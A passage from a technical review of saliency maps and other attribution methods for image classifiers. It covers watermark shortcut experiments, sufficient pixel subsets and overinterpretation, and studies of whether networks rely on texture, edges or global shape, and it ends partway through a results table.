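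The results varied widely between tasks and networks, and no method was best throughout. With the smoothed background, the Laplace filter beat nearly all the saliency methods in RIGID and XOR. In RIGID it came first for the fully connected network and almost first for the convolutional one. Saliency methods did better on precision, where most of them beat the control maps in most settings.

The smoothed background gives the Laplace filter a large advantage. On a steady ramp of brightness, such as 12, 14, 16, the filter's output is zero because the neighbours on either side average out to the central pixel. The filter therefore gives little response to most of a smooth background and responds mainly to the tetromino. The shapes in RIGID also stand out clearly, and Clark and colleagues warn that objects in realistic problems are usually much less conspicuous. The filter's success shows that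 the test was easy for an edge detector, which makes the worse results of so many saliency methods more revealing.

A map that shows only the outline of a tetromino can get a perfect score for importance mass accuracy, provided the outline lies within the shape. But when Clark and colleagues compared four kinds of map by the earth mover's score, an outline came last, behind a map of only part of the shape. The Laplace filter did well on both measures, so its success wasn't just due to a measure that favours outlines.

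Most methods did worse on smoothed noise than on white noise. Clark and colleagues attribute this to suppressors and count scores on the background as false positives. Some of those scores may be correct if a map is meant to show what the network relies on, because a network that cancels noise uses the surrounding pixels. The paper does not test this by changing the background and measuring the logits. Its results therefore show that the maps locate class information poorly, but not how far they misrepresent what the networks rely on.

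### Lesions without sharp edges

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, repeated part of the tetromino test with their own method, PatternLocal. It starts from LIME, which alters an image many times and fits a linear model to the network's outputs, or from a similar method. PatternLocal then replaces each feature's weight with a score based on how the feature varies together with the linear model's output across similar training images:

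PatternLocal score = covariance(feature, output) / (variance(output) + λ)

Here λ is a small constant that keeps the result stable. In the example of the object and the wall, the object's covariance with the output is 1 and the wall's is 0, so the suppressor disappears.

PatternLocal clearly beat the other saliency methods on XOR and RIGID. But on RIGID with smoothed noise, it did no better than the Sobel and Laplace edge filters, and sometimes did worse. Gjølbye and colleagues attribute this to the tetrominoes' sharp lines, which edge filters detect especially easily.

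They therefore also used brain scans with artificial lesions that have soft boundaries. Each scan contains three to five lesions, either all compact or all irregular, and a convolutional network has to tell which kind they are. The table shows how much of each map's absolute score lay inside the lesions, first for the whole map and then for only the scores above 0.9, with the highest score scaled to 1.

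| Map | All scores | Only scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 10.6% | 46.2% |
| Gradient | 6.7% | 19.6% |
| Guided backpropagation | 6.7% | 19.7% |
| Sobel filter | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Laplace filter | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| PatternLocal | 3.1% | 17.3% |
| LIME | 2.9% | 2.4% |

The gradient-based methods now beat the edge filters, whose strongest responses all lay outside the lesions, presumably on the anatomy of the brain. An edge filter's rank in such tests therefore depends heavily on whether the planted feature has the sharpest edges in the picture. The gradient-based maps still weren't good. Even Integrated Gradients put nearly 90% of its total score outside the lesions, and its result for the highest scores varied enormously between scans.

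PatternLocal did poorly when all scores counted. When only the highest scores counted, it had the best result on the earth mover's distance, though not on the share inside the lesions. Its design also makes it unsuitable for measuring a model's reliance on a feature. In the example of the object and the wall, it would give the wall a score of zero, although changing the wall can reverse the model's decision.

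### A watermark on cats and dogs

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of whether maps reflect learned features. In a well-known example from 2019, relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and the watermark was indeed more common in one class. Many people concluded that such maps can reveal when a network has learned a shortcut. Clark and colleagues asked whether the map would have highlighted the watermark even if the network had not learned to use it.

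They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 × 128 pixels, and added a light, translucent logo with text near the top of some of them. They trained networks under three conditions:

- **Tied to the class:** 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark.
- **Balanced:** 50% of each class had it.
- **Absent:** no training picture had it.

The watermark appeared in half of the training pictures in both the tied and the balanced condition, and only its connection with the class differed. The researchers trained 25 networks per condition, using five divisions of the data and five random starting points for each division.

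The next table shows how well the networks separated cats from dogs on new pictures, measured by the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen dog picture gets a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat picture, so guessing would give 50%.

| Watermark in training | Test: tied to the class | Test: balanced | Test: absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to the class | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
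| Balanced | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| Absent | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The networks from the tied condition clearly used the watermark, because their performance fell by 13 percentage points when it no longer indicated the class. The networks from the balanced condition did about equally well on all three test sets.

Clark and colleagues then made two versions of every test picture, one with the watermark and one without. They computed maps with five methods: DeconvNet, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, relevance propagation with the ε-rule, and relevance propagation with the αβ-rule. Gradient SHAP resembles Integrated Gradients but averages gradients at random points between the image and a reference input. The αβ-rule weights positive contributions by 2 and negative ones by 1. A Laplace filter and the raw image served as controls.

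For each map, they calculated the relative importance of the watermark:

RIW = average absolute score on the watermark's pixels / average absolute score in the whole image

The watermark covers 1,983 pixels, or 12% of the image, so an RIW of 2 means it holds 24% of the total score. The table gives averages over the watermarked cat and dog pictures.

| Map | Tied in training | Balanced in training | Absent in training |
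|---|---|---|---|
| DeconvNet | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Relevance propagation, ε-rule | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Relevance propagation, αβ-rule | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Laplace filter | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Raw image | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The watermark's pixels got about twice the average score in every condition, though DeconvNet's figures were lower. In the same pictures without the watermark, pixels in the same positions scored 1.0 to 1.2 times the average. Placing the watermark at random positions gave similar results.

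Clark and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in RIW each factor explained. Across all three training conditions, the presence of the watermark in the test picture explained between 45% (DeconvNet) and 67% (the ε-rule). When they compared only the tied and balanced conditions, the training condition explained 2% to 3%. A viewer could hardly tell from these maps whether a network had learned the shortcut, although the two kinds of network behaved very differently on the balanced test set.

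Training had a larger effect when the comparison included networks that had never seen the watermark, and it then explained 8% to 31% of the variation. The watermark's scores were highest for these networks, which is evidence that the maps do not simply ignore the model.

### Separating brightness from edges

The watermark was both bright and full of sharp edges, so either property could have raised its scores. To separate their effects, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour code, so that 0 meant the brightest value and 1 the darkest, and trained new networks. A watermark pixel of 0.9 with surroundings of 0.4 became 0.1 with surroundings of 0.6. The picture looks the same to a person and the Laplace filter's absolute output doesn't change, but the watermark now has low values instead of high ones.

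The five methods split into two groups:

| Map | Effect of adding the watermark, reversed colour code |
|---|---|
| DeconvNet | RIW still rises |
| Relevance propagation, αβ-rule | RIW still rises |
| Integrated Gradients | RIW falls for tied and balanced training, with no visible change for absent |
| Gradient SHAP | RIW falls |
| Relevance propagation, ε-rule | RIW falls |

DeconvNet and the αβ-rule behaved like the edge filter. The other three methods mostly followed pixel values, as expected, since they multiply by the input and so favour pixels with high values. For these three, brightness explains more of the original result than edges do. Subtracting an average colour from the images first would put pixels close to that average at a disadvantage, instead of black ones.

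This experiment is the study's strongest evidence that some of the maps are wrong about the networks. With the reversed code, networks from the tied condition still relied on the watermark. Their performance dropped from 92.2% to 78.2% when the watermark stopped indicating the class, almost the same drop as with the normal code. But adding the watermark now lowered its share of the score with three of the five methods. Changing how the pixels were numbered had reversed the result for those methods without making the networks rely on the watermark any less.

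In a second study, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of entire pictures. They took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and stored each as hue, lightness and saturation channels. In the tied condition, they darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced condition, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. In the third condition, they gave all pictures the same standard distribution of lightness.

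The networks from the tied condition again learned the shortcut, scoring 96.8% when lightness indicated the class but only 64.3% on balanced pictures. To analyse the maps, the researchers divided the lightness channel's total score by the average total of the three channels. In every training condition, four of the five methods gave a higher ratio for lightened pictures and a lower ratio for darkened ones.

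What the networks had learned doesn't easily explain that pattern. In the tied condition, darkness indicated an animal just as strongly as brightness indicated a vehicle, so a map of class information should have raised the channel's share in both cases. Only DeconvNet raised it in both, and only slightly, and its scores showed no noticeable difference in the other two conditions. The result concerns brightness rather than edges. It also doesn't show that DeconvNet is reliable in general, because its watermark scores hardly differed between tied and balanced training.

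### How far the watermark result goes

Clark and colleagues conclude that maps depend mainly on how much a structure stands out in the test picture, in brightness or contrast, and much less on what the network learned. Their evidence is strong by the association standard, because the watermark got nearly the same score in the balanced condition, where it contained no information about the class, as in the tied condition.

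The evidence about reliance is weaker because the study did not measure how much the watermark changed each network's output. It could easily have calculated the change in the logit, because every test picture existed with and without the watermark. If the watermark changed the logits of the balanced networks as much as those of the tied networks, similar maps for the two groups would be correct. The balanced networks' steady performance across the three test sets makes a large effect unlikely, but it doesn't show how individual logits changed.

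The networks that had never seen the watermark probably did respond to it. Their performance fell from 89.8% on clean pictures to 87.1% when half of each class had the watermark, and to 84.7% when mostly dogs had it. If the watermark had only added random disturbance, the last two figures should be about the same. The lower figure for mostly dogs suggests that the watermark tended to push the output towards "cat", which lowers performance most when most of the watermarked pictures show dogs. Part of the watermark's high score in these networks may therefore reflect real influence on the output.

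Absolute scores also make the balanced condition hard to interpret. In the example of the object and the wall, suppose η is a watermark covering both, rather than a change in lighting. Without the watermark, a picture of class 1 has the values 1 and 0, and gradient times input gives scores of 1 and 0. With η = 3, the values are 4 and 3 and the scores are 4 and −3. The output is 1 in both cases, but the total absolute score rises from 1 to 7.

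A network that has learned to cancel a watermark can thus give its pixels large scores even though the watermark as a whole has no effect. Each score is still correct, because changing that pixel alone would change the output. Adding up the signed scores would reveal the cancellation, but the study used absolute values, which hide it. Clark and colleagues considered suppression as an explanation but rejected it. They expected it to make balanced networks give the watermark higher scores than networks that had never seen it, and theirs were lower. That comparison can't rule out suppression in the balanced networks, because the unfamiliar watermark may have disturbed the other networks for a different reason.

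The low scores for pictures without a watermark are hard to interpret for a similar reason. For networks from the tied condition, a missing watermark is as informative as a present one, so Clark and colleagues argue that a map of class information should highlight the watermark's usual place in both cases. But a black reference input has no watermark either, so a method that compares the picture with black may assign little importance to that place when the watermark is missing, even if the network uses its absence.

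The figures of 45% to 67% and at most 3% also depend on the contrasts that the researchers chose. Adding a bright logo changes a picture drastically, whereas the tied and balanced networks were trained on the same animals with equally many watermarks, and differed only in how the watermarks were divided between the classes. A stronger link with the class, such as a watermark on every dog and no cat, might have made the training condition matter more.

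All the networks in the watermark study had the same small architecture, with three convolutional layers, each followed by max-pooling. The researchers left the saliency methods at their default settings, as many users do, and did not test the plain gradient or Grad-CAM. The results may not apply to large ImageNet classifiers or vision transformers.

Even with these limits, a watermark highlighted in the map is not evidence of a shortcut. The watermark was highlighted whether or not the network had learned one, but changing how often each class had the watermark in the test set clearly exposed the shortcut. A developer who finds a highlighted logo should therefore add and remove it in pictures of both classes and record the logits. A control classifier trained on balanced pictures can then show how brightly the logo would appear without the shortcut.

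## Can a classifier decide on a few scattered pixels?

Pooling in convolutional networks produces scattered dots in saliency maps, but a map of scattered dots could also be right if the classifier needs only a few pixels. One way to find out is to hide most of the picture and see whether the classifier gives the same answer. A sufficient pixel subset is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the model's confidence above a threshold when all others are masked. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposed an algorithm for finding such subsets.

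### Backward selection

The algorithm masks a pixel by replacing it with the dataset's average value. It masks one pixel at a time, always choosing the one whose masking lowers the classifier's confidence least, until the whole image is masked. It then restores the pixels in reverse order and stops when the confidence reaches the threshold.

Suppose a picture has five pixels, A to E. The network's confidence is 0.95 if A and B are both visible. Otherwise, it is 0.92 if C and D are both visible and 0.10 if they are not. The threshold is 0.9. The table shows the confidence after masking each remaining pixel, with ties going to the earlier letter.

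| Still visible | Without A | Without B | Without C | Without D | Without E | Pixel masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | C |
| A, B, D, E | 0.10 | 0.10 | | 0.95 | 0.95 | D |
| A, B, E | 0.10 | 0.10 | | | 0.95 | E |
| A, B | 0.10 | 0.10 | | | | A |

The algorithm masks B last. Restoring B gives a confidence of 0.10, and restoring A as well raises it to 0.95, so the subset is {A, B}. To find more subsets, the algorithm keeps A and B masked and repeats the process on C, D and E, which gives {C, D}. E alone gives a confidence of 0.10, so the search ends. Removing any one pixel from a subset takes the confidence below the threshold, but the algorithm may miss a smaller subset elsewhere in the picture.

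### The faster version

Backward selection needs about p²/2 runs of the network for a picture with p pixels. For Inception v3, which takes pictures of 299 × 299 pixels, that is about 4 billion runs per picture. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) therefore estimate the effect of masking each pixel from a single backward pass. They mask the 100 pixels whose masking should lower the network's confidence least, then compute the gradient again and repeat, which takes about 900 steps.

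Let Mᵢ be 0 for a visible pixel and 1 for a masked one. With the mask written as M, the estimate is

∂f(x ⊙ (1 − M))/∂Mᵢ = −xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

where f is the confidence, and the derivative on the right is taken at the partly masked picture. This is gradient times input with the sign reversed, added up over the colour channels. If six pixels have gradient times input scores of 0.4, −0.1, 0, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, and the batch size is two, the algorithm first masks the pixels with −0.2 and −0.1. It checks the final subset by running the network, so the subset is always sufficient, but it may be larger than the one the slower algorithm would find.

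### High confidence on a few per cent of the pixels

Carter and colleagues applied the original algorithm to three CIFAR-10 networks, looking for subsets of pixels that kept the confidence at 99% or more. They also tested each network on the last 5% of pixels left during backward selection, about 51 of 1,024.

| Network | Average subset at 99% confidence | Accuracy, full images | Accuracy, selected 5% | Accuracy, random 5% |
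|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 2.4% of pixels | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 2.5% | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 2.2% | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

The networks were on average slightly more confident about the selected 5% than about the full picture. Some of this is ordinary overconfidence. After the researchers recalibrated the networks to bring confidence closer to accuracy, the average subset size grew from 2.5% to 3.5% for ResNet18. For VGG16 it grew to 8.3%, but only 23 test images still reached 99% confidence.

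On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed an average of 9.14% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence. Class averages ranged from 1.1% for bearskin hats to 40.0% for English foxhounds. In a picture of a pizza, the pixels it needed were mostly on the rim of the plate and the table, and in a picture of a traffic light, they were in the sky.

Four people tried to classify 100 CIFAR-10 pictures with at least half the pixels masked. They were right 19.2% of the time when they saw 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%, where guessing would give 10%. Comparing these scores with the networks' is somewhat unfair to the participants, because the algorithm had selected the pixels to suit the networks. Carter and colleagues call the networks' behaviour overinterpretation, which means finding strong evidence for a class in parts of a picture that mean nothing to people.

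Averaging the logits of several networks made the subsets larger, and so did input dropout, which sets a random 20% of the pixels to zero in training and testing. Dropout lowered ResNet18's accuracy on normal pictures from 95.2% to 94.2% but raised it from 75.1% to 80.4% on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted ones. Larger subsets don't necessarily mean that these models use more meaningful features, though. An ensemble needs enough pixels for the combined output of its networks to be confident, and a model that loses a fifth of its input at random needs extra pixels to make up for those it loses.

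### "Edge-heavy" subsets

The paper describes some of the CIFAR-10 subsets as "edge-heavy", meaning that heatmaps of the selected pixels' positions show many of them near the image border. The term does not refer to edges in the sense of sharp changes in brightness or colour, so it is not evidence that the networks rely on outlines.

Even the concentration at the border depends on the algorithm. The original algorithm's subsets for ResNet20 clustered along the bottom of the picture, but the clusters moved towards the centre when the researchers broke ties at random instead of in a fixed order. For ResNet18, the faster algorithm produced border-heavy subsets where the original one had not. Carter and colleagues correctly reply that both kinds of subset are sufficient, but that means a subset's location can't show which part of the picture the network relies on most.

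This matters for ImageNet, where they used only the faster algorithm. They take the concentration of Inception v3's subsets at the border as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. The selection rule may explain part of that concentration. At each step, the algorithm masks the pixels with the most negative gradient-times-input scores, which are likely to be in areas where the network is sensitive. Pixels with scores near zero, such as those in a plain background, can stay unmasked for many rounds. Consistent with this, the researchers found that the most salient pixels were often among the first masked.

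### Sufficient but not necessary

The sufficiency test keeps a set of pixels and masks the rest, so it doesn't show how much the classifier relies on those pixels when the rest of the image is present. In the five-pixel picture, {A, B} is sufficient, yet masking both pixels in the full picture only lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.92, because C and D still support the predicted class. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) calls a minimal set of pixels necessary if masking it alone changes the predicted class. Here {A, C} is necessary but not sufficient. Carter and colleagues did not report how masking only the sufficient subset affected the confidence.

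Real pictures often contain several sufficient subsets. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) divided 5,000 ImageNet pictures into 7 × 7 patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the original confidence. About 30% of the pictures had more than one such set, even when the sets could share at most one patch. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) shows a picture that ResNet-50 labels "tennis racket". Two subsets include part of the racket and give a confidence of about 0.23. A third shows part of the player's shorts and gives 0.25. The network clearly associates the shorts with rackets, but it may still recognise the racket without them.

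A sufficient subset can also stop being sufficient when more of the picture is added back. In Kelly and Chockler's example, ResNet-50 classifies both a full picture and a small subset of its pixels as "ladybug". Adding a few more of the picture's pixels to the subset changes the classification to "eft", a young newt. The subset therefore shows how the network classifies one particular masked picture, and the network may combine the same pixels differently when the rest of the picture is present.

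### Unfamiliar pictures and a very large search

As in removal tests, the masked pictures are unlike anything in the training data. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out random 16 × 16 patches of ImageNet pictures and found that ResNet-50's answers shifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of the picture was blacked out, most of its answers had little to do with the original content.

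That can't be the whole explanation for the CIFAR-10 result, because random 5% subsets reduced accuracy to chance while selected ones left it almost unchanged. Backward selection tries about 525,000 masked versions of each CIFAR-10 picture and at every step keeps the one with the highest confidence. A search this large may well find odd arrangements of pixels that happen to fool the network, much as an attacker finds small changes that do. Carter and colleagues distinguish their subsets from such attacks because the pixels that remain are unmodified, but the algorithm does modify the other 95% and chooses which pixels those are.

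Other networks also classify these subsets poorly. The ResNet18 that selected the pixels classified 94.8% of the 5% pictures correctly. Accuracy was only 25.8% for a second ResNet18 trained in the same way from different starting weights, 29.2% for ResNet20 and 27.5% for VGG16. Carter and colleagues infer that many different patterns in the data can support the same accuracy. The figures also fit the idea that the search exploits quirks of one network.

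The result also depends on the filler. A subset that is sufficient with one fixed filler may not remain sufficient when an attacker alters the other pixels within set limits, and *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) distinguishes these two kinds of sufficiency.

### What retraining adds

To check that the subsets reflect more than the peculiarities of one network, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the selected 5% of each training picture. A new ResNet20 reached 92.49% accuracy on test pictures reduced in the same way, compared with 50.25% when the pixels were random. This network was trained on masked pictures, so they were no longer unfamiliar inputs, and patterns that vary randomly from picture to picture would not help it classify new ones. The random-pixel result also shows that about 51 scattered pixels can support a decision far better than guessing, which agrees with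 ROAR's finding that a random tenth of an ImageNet picture is enough for many correct answers.

The much higher figure for selected pixels is harder to interpret, because a trained network was also used to select the pixels in the test pictures. The algorithm keeps pixels that support the class predicted by that network, so the selection itself may reveal the prediction. The next table gives the accuracy of new networks trained and tested on 5% subsets of the pixels. Each row uses the subsets that one network selected.

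| Subsets selected by | Selecting network | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.48% | 92.49% | 92.53% | 92.47% |
| ResNet18 | 94.76% | 94.88% | 94.96% | 94.88% |
| VGG16 | 93.27% | 92.05% | 92.57% | 92.60% |

Accuracy depends mainly on which network selected the pixels and hardly at all on which network was trained on them. ResNet20 is more accurate on the 5% of pixels selected by ResNet18 (94.88%) than when trained and tested on full pictures (92.52%). Masking can't add information about the picture, so the improvement almost certainly comes from ResNet18's better classification, which its choice of pixels passes on to ResNet20. Carter and colleagues instead interpret the agreement across architectures as evidence that the subsets contain valid signals that any network can use.

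Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that the choice of pixels can itself reveal the class. They studied a method that trains one network to select pixels and another to classify the digit from the selection. On MNIST, the pair reached 96.0% accuracy with a single pixel per image. Although one pixel's brightness can't identify a digit, the first network can signal the digit by selecting a different position for each one. They warn that a classifier retrained to test saliency maps can learn such a code. Rong and colleagues' measurements of the class information in masks, described earlier, suggest the same danger with ordinary saliency maps.

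Backward selection isn't trained to encode the first network's decision, and the pixels it keeps need not reveal that decision through their exact positions, since new ResNet20s still reached 92.26% accuracy when the researchers randomly shifted and mirrored the training pictures. But if a picture contains some evidence for "cat" and some for "dog", keeping only the evidence for "cat" would be enough to reveal the first network's decision to the next one, even though every remaining pixel is genuine.

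The ImageNet results fit this explanation. If a subset of pixels mainly conveys one class, it should improve a network's top prediction but be of little use when that class is wrong. New Inception v3 networks trained on a selected 10% of the pixels ranked the right class first 71.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% for networks trained on random pixels. But they ranked it in the top five less often, 83.7% of the time compared with 85.4%.

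Jethani and colleagues' remedy is to train the evaluating network on randomly masked pictures and then test it on the selected pixels. The network learns how pixel values relate to the class, but it can't learn to infer the class from which pixels were selected. Carter and colleagues did train networks on random 5% subsets, but they tested them only on random subsets and full pictures. Without testing those networks on the selected pixels, we can't tell how much of the 92.49% comes from the pixel values and how much from the selection.

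### Vision transformers and other recent networks

Carter and colleagues show only one example for a vision transformer, which they say suggests the same problem. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) provide much broader evidence, from 15 networks and 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Their algorithm masks combinations of large blocks, divides the useful blocks into smaller ones and ranks the pixels by how much they contribute. It then adds pixels in that order until the network's top class matches the one for the full picture.

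| Networks (three of each, except Inception v3) | Average subset, share of the image |
|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 23.9% |
| ResNet152 | 13.4% to 14.4% |
| ViT, the standard vision transformer | 9.9% to 15.6% |
| EVA, a larger vision transformer | 5.4% to 7.0% |
| ConvNeXt-V2, a modern convolutional network | 5.0% to 8.1% |

Small sufficient subsets therefore exist for vision transformers too. The figure for Inception v3 is more than twice the 9.14% that Carter and colleagues found, even though keeping the top class is usually easier than keeping 90% confidence. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a subset kept the top class with a confidence of only 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the full picture. The search method thus strongly affects subset size, and a search that starts with blocks will probably miss many scattered subsets.

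For the same reason, the study doesn't show that transformers decide based on meaningless dots. Kelly and colleagues cite earlier work in which the subsets this algorithm found almost always lay inside or overlapped the object that people had outlined. They suggest that the very small subsets found for the largest networks may be a sign of overfitting. Another possible reason is that these networks tolerate masking. Jain and colleagues found that a small vision transformer still gave sensible answers when they removed patches from its input altogether, which can't be done with a convolutional network.

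The two studies also report opposite results for misclassified images. Carter and colleagues found smaller subsets for misclassified CIFAR-10 images than for correctly classified ones, while Kelly and colleagues found that the subsets for misclassified images were larger, by 2.6% of the image. Subset size is therefore not yet a reliable sign of a misclassification.

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, divided each picture into 49 coarse patches to avoid the odd arrangements that a pixel-level search can find. Minimal sets that kept 90% of the original confidence averaged 7.3 patches for ResNet-50 and 8.0 for the transformer Swin-T, or about 15% and 16% of the picture. The networks differed more when the researchers removed further patches from these sets. An average of 7,268 reduced sets per picture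 kept at least half the original confidence for Swin-T, compared with 297 for ResNet-50. Swin-T's decisions seem to depend on many parts of the picture, so removing one part often weakens a decision without reversing it.

*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) searches for minimal sets inside the network instead of in the picture. For vision transformers, it removes patch tokens just before the last block of layers and always keeps the class token. By then, the class token has collected information from the whole picture, and the patch tokens have exchanged information with one another. So even if a small set of tokens is enough at that stage, the corresponding patches might not be enough on their own.

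### Should a faithful map look meaningless?

Carter and colleagues argue that if a model relies only on patterns that mean nothing to people, any faithful saliency map of it should look like nonsense. A method designed to produce maps that people find sensible would then hide the problem. The argument is sound, and it is a good reason not to reject a map just because it shows scattered dots. But it assumes that the model relies on such patterns, which their experiments establish for heavily masked pictures but not for full ones.

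A scattered sufficient subset also doesn't confirm that a scattered saliency map is right, since the two may highlight different pixels. *What Pixels Are Enough?* points out that a small change to a pixel can strongly affect the output even when other parts of the picture contain the same information. A gradient map should highlight that pixel, but a sufficient subset can leave it out. In the 2018 paper, Carter and colleagues compared their sufficient subsets with Integrated Gradients scores on a network that rates beer reviews. When they kept only the highest-scoring words, as many as their own subset contained, the network's output often fell well below the threshold.

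## Do image classifiers themselves rely on edges and outlines?

A network that recognises a heavily masked picture may use different evidence when it is given the whole picture. To study this without a saliency map, researchers can change the edges, texture or shape in a picture and record how the network's output changes.

These experiments don't all concern edges in the same sense. Texture is a pattern that repeats across a surface, such as brick or fur, and it usually contains many edges. A dog's fur has thousands of short ones, and the dog's outline is one long chain of them. Global shape is the arrangement of parts into a whole. So a network can depend heavily on edges and still ignore global shape, and a preference for texture over shape is not evidence against reliance on edges.

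### A cat with an elephant's skin

The best-known experiment sets shape against texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. (CNN stands for convolutional neural network.) They combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 texture images to get 1,280 conflict images. People and four networks assigned each one to one of 16 categories. The score counts only answers that match the shape or the texture:

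shape preference = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

The preference for texture came more from the training data than from the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet pictures in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape preference of 81%.

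A network doesn't have to learn global shape to classify many ordinary ImageNet pictures. A modified ResNet-50 that can only combine evidence from separate 9 × 9 pixel windows had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of them, compared with 92.9% for the normal ResNet-50. After training on repainted pictures, the modified network had the right class in its top five for 10.0% of those pictures, and the normal network for 79.0%.

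### Silhouettes, line drawings and scrambled parts

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) removed or altered surface detail in several ways. The table gives VGG-19's results, counting an answer as correct if the object was among the network's top five classes.

| Pictures | Correct |
|---|---|
| Silhouettes filled with another object's texture | 8 of 40 |
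| Glass figurines | 2 of 20 |
| Outline drawings | 2 of 40 |
| Black silhouettes on white | 20 of 40 |
| The same silhouettes in red on white | 9 of 40 |
| The same silhouettes in white on black | 7 of 40 |
| Outlines of the same silhouettes | 3 of 40 |
| Black silhouettes with their parts rearranged | 5 of 6 |
| Black silhouettes with a sawtooth contour | 0 of 6 |

The last two rows show the effects of local edges and global shape separately. Rearranging the parts of a camel or a violin destroyed the overall shape but kept most of the short stretches of contour, and VGG-19 still recognised nearly all of the objects. People who saw the rearranged silhouettes for one second were right only 23% of the time. With the sawtooth contour, which kept the overall shape but changed the short stretches, people were right 92% of the time, while the correct class fell to an average rank of 96 in VGG-19's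 output.

The test used only six objects, all of which VGG-19 had recognised before the changes. The sawtooth also introduced new features, since the network often classified the altered objects as poodles and other curly-haired dogs. Still, small changes along the contour drastically altered the output, which is direct evidence that the network relies on local edges.

The failure on outline drawings is weaker evidence about how networks classify photographs. "Envelope" was among the top five answers for 19 of the 40 drawings, probably because photographs of envelopes also show thin dark lines on white. In a photograph, an object's contour separates two different surfaces, whereas a drawn line has the same white paper on both sides. A network could easily depend on the first kind of edge and still fail to recognise objects from the second.

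The tests with texture-filled silhouettes did not show a clear preference for texture either. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for five objects and the texture for four. When Baker and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two labels, the texture label was more probable for 23 objects and the shape label for 17. The shape label was more probable for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only three of the 20 animals. A later paper from the same line of research, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, summarises this result as the networks having "classified based on texture", which is stronger than the original counts support.

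### Newer models recognise silhouettes and contours

The best models no longer do as poorly on silhouettes as models did in 2018. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes from Geirhos and colleagues' study. Of these models, 34 were right more often than the ten people in that study, who averaged 72%. The 45 models include versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, which answered in words.

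For image-only networks, Athreya and Malladi compared the internal activations produced by each silhouette with the average activations for other silhouettes of each class, rather than using the networks' own class scores. The result shows that the activations contain enough information to recognise a silhouette, but the networks may not use that information to classify photographs.

*Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that the leading models of the time recognised the shapes of familiar objects much better than abstract shapes, while people were almost perfect on both.

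Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, tested more than 1,000 models on contours extracted from photographs of everyday objects. Most models did about as well as people when the contours were complete. The researchers then broke the contours into fragments. With 35% of the fragments left, people still recognised half of the objects, while most models scored barely above the chance level of 8.3%, even after the researchers had trained a new final layer on similar pictures.

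Models trained on larger datasets tended to do better on fragments, with a correlation of 0.81, and GPT-4o came close to human accuracy. Both people and models did better when the fragments were short lines than when they were dots, so the direction of a short edge helps recognition as well as its position.

### Suppressing one feature at a time

A conflict test never asks how well a network would do without texture or without shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, tested this with 800 ImageNet pictures in 16 categories, which they altered in four ways:

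- **Global shape:** They cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- **Local shape:** They did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, which gives pieces about 37 pixels wide.
- **Texture:** They applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves strong edges.
- **Colour:** They converted the picture to grey.

The table shows how much of its original accuracy each network kept. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, but the second was trained with a modern procedure that altered the training pictures in more varied ways.

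| Observer | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
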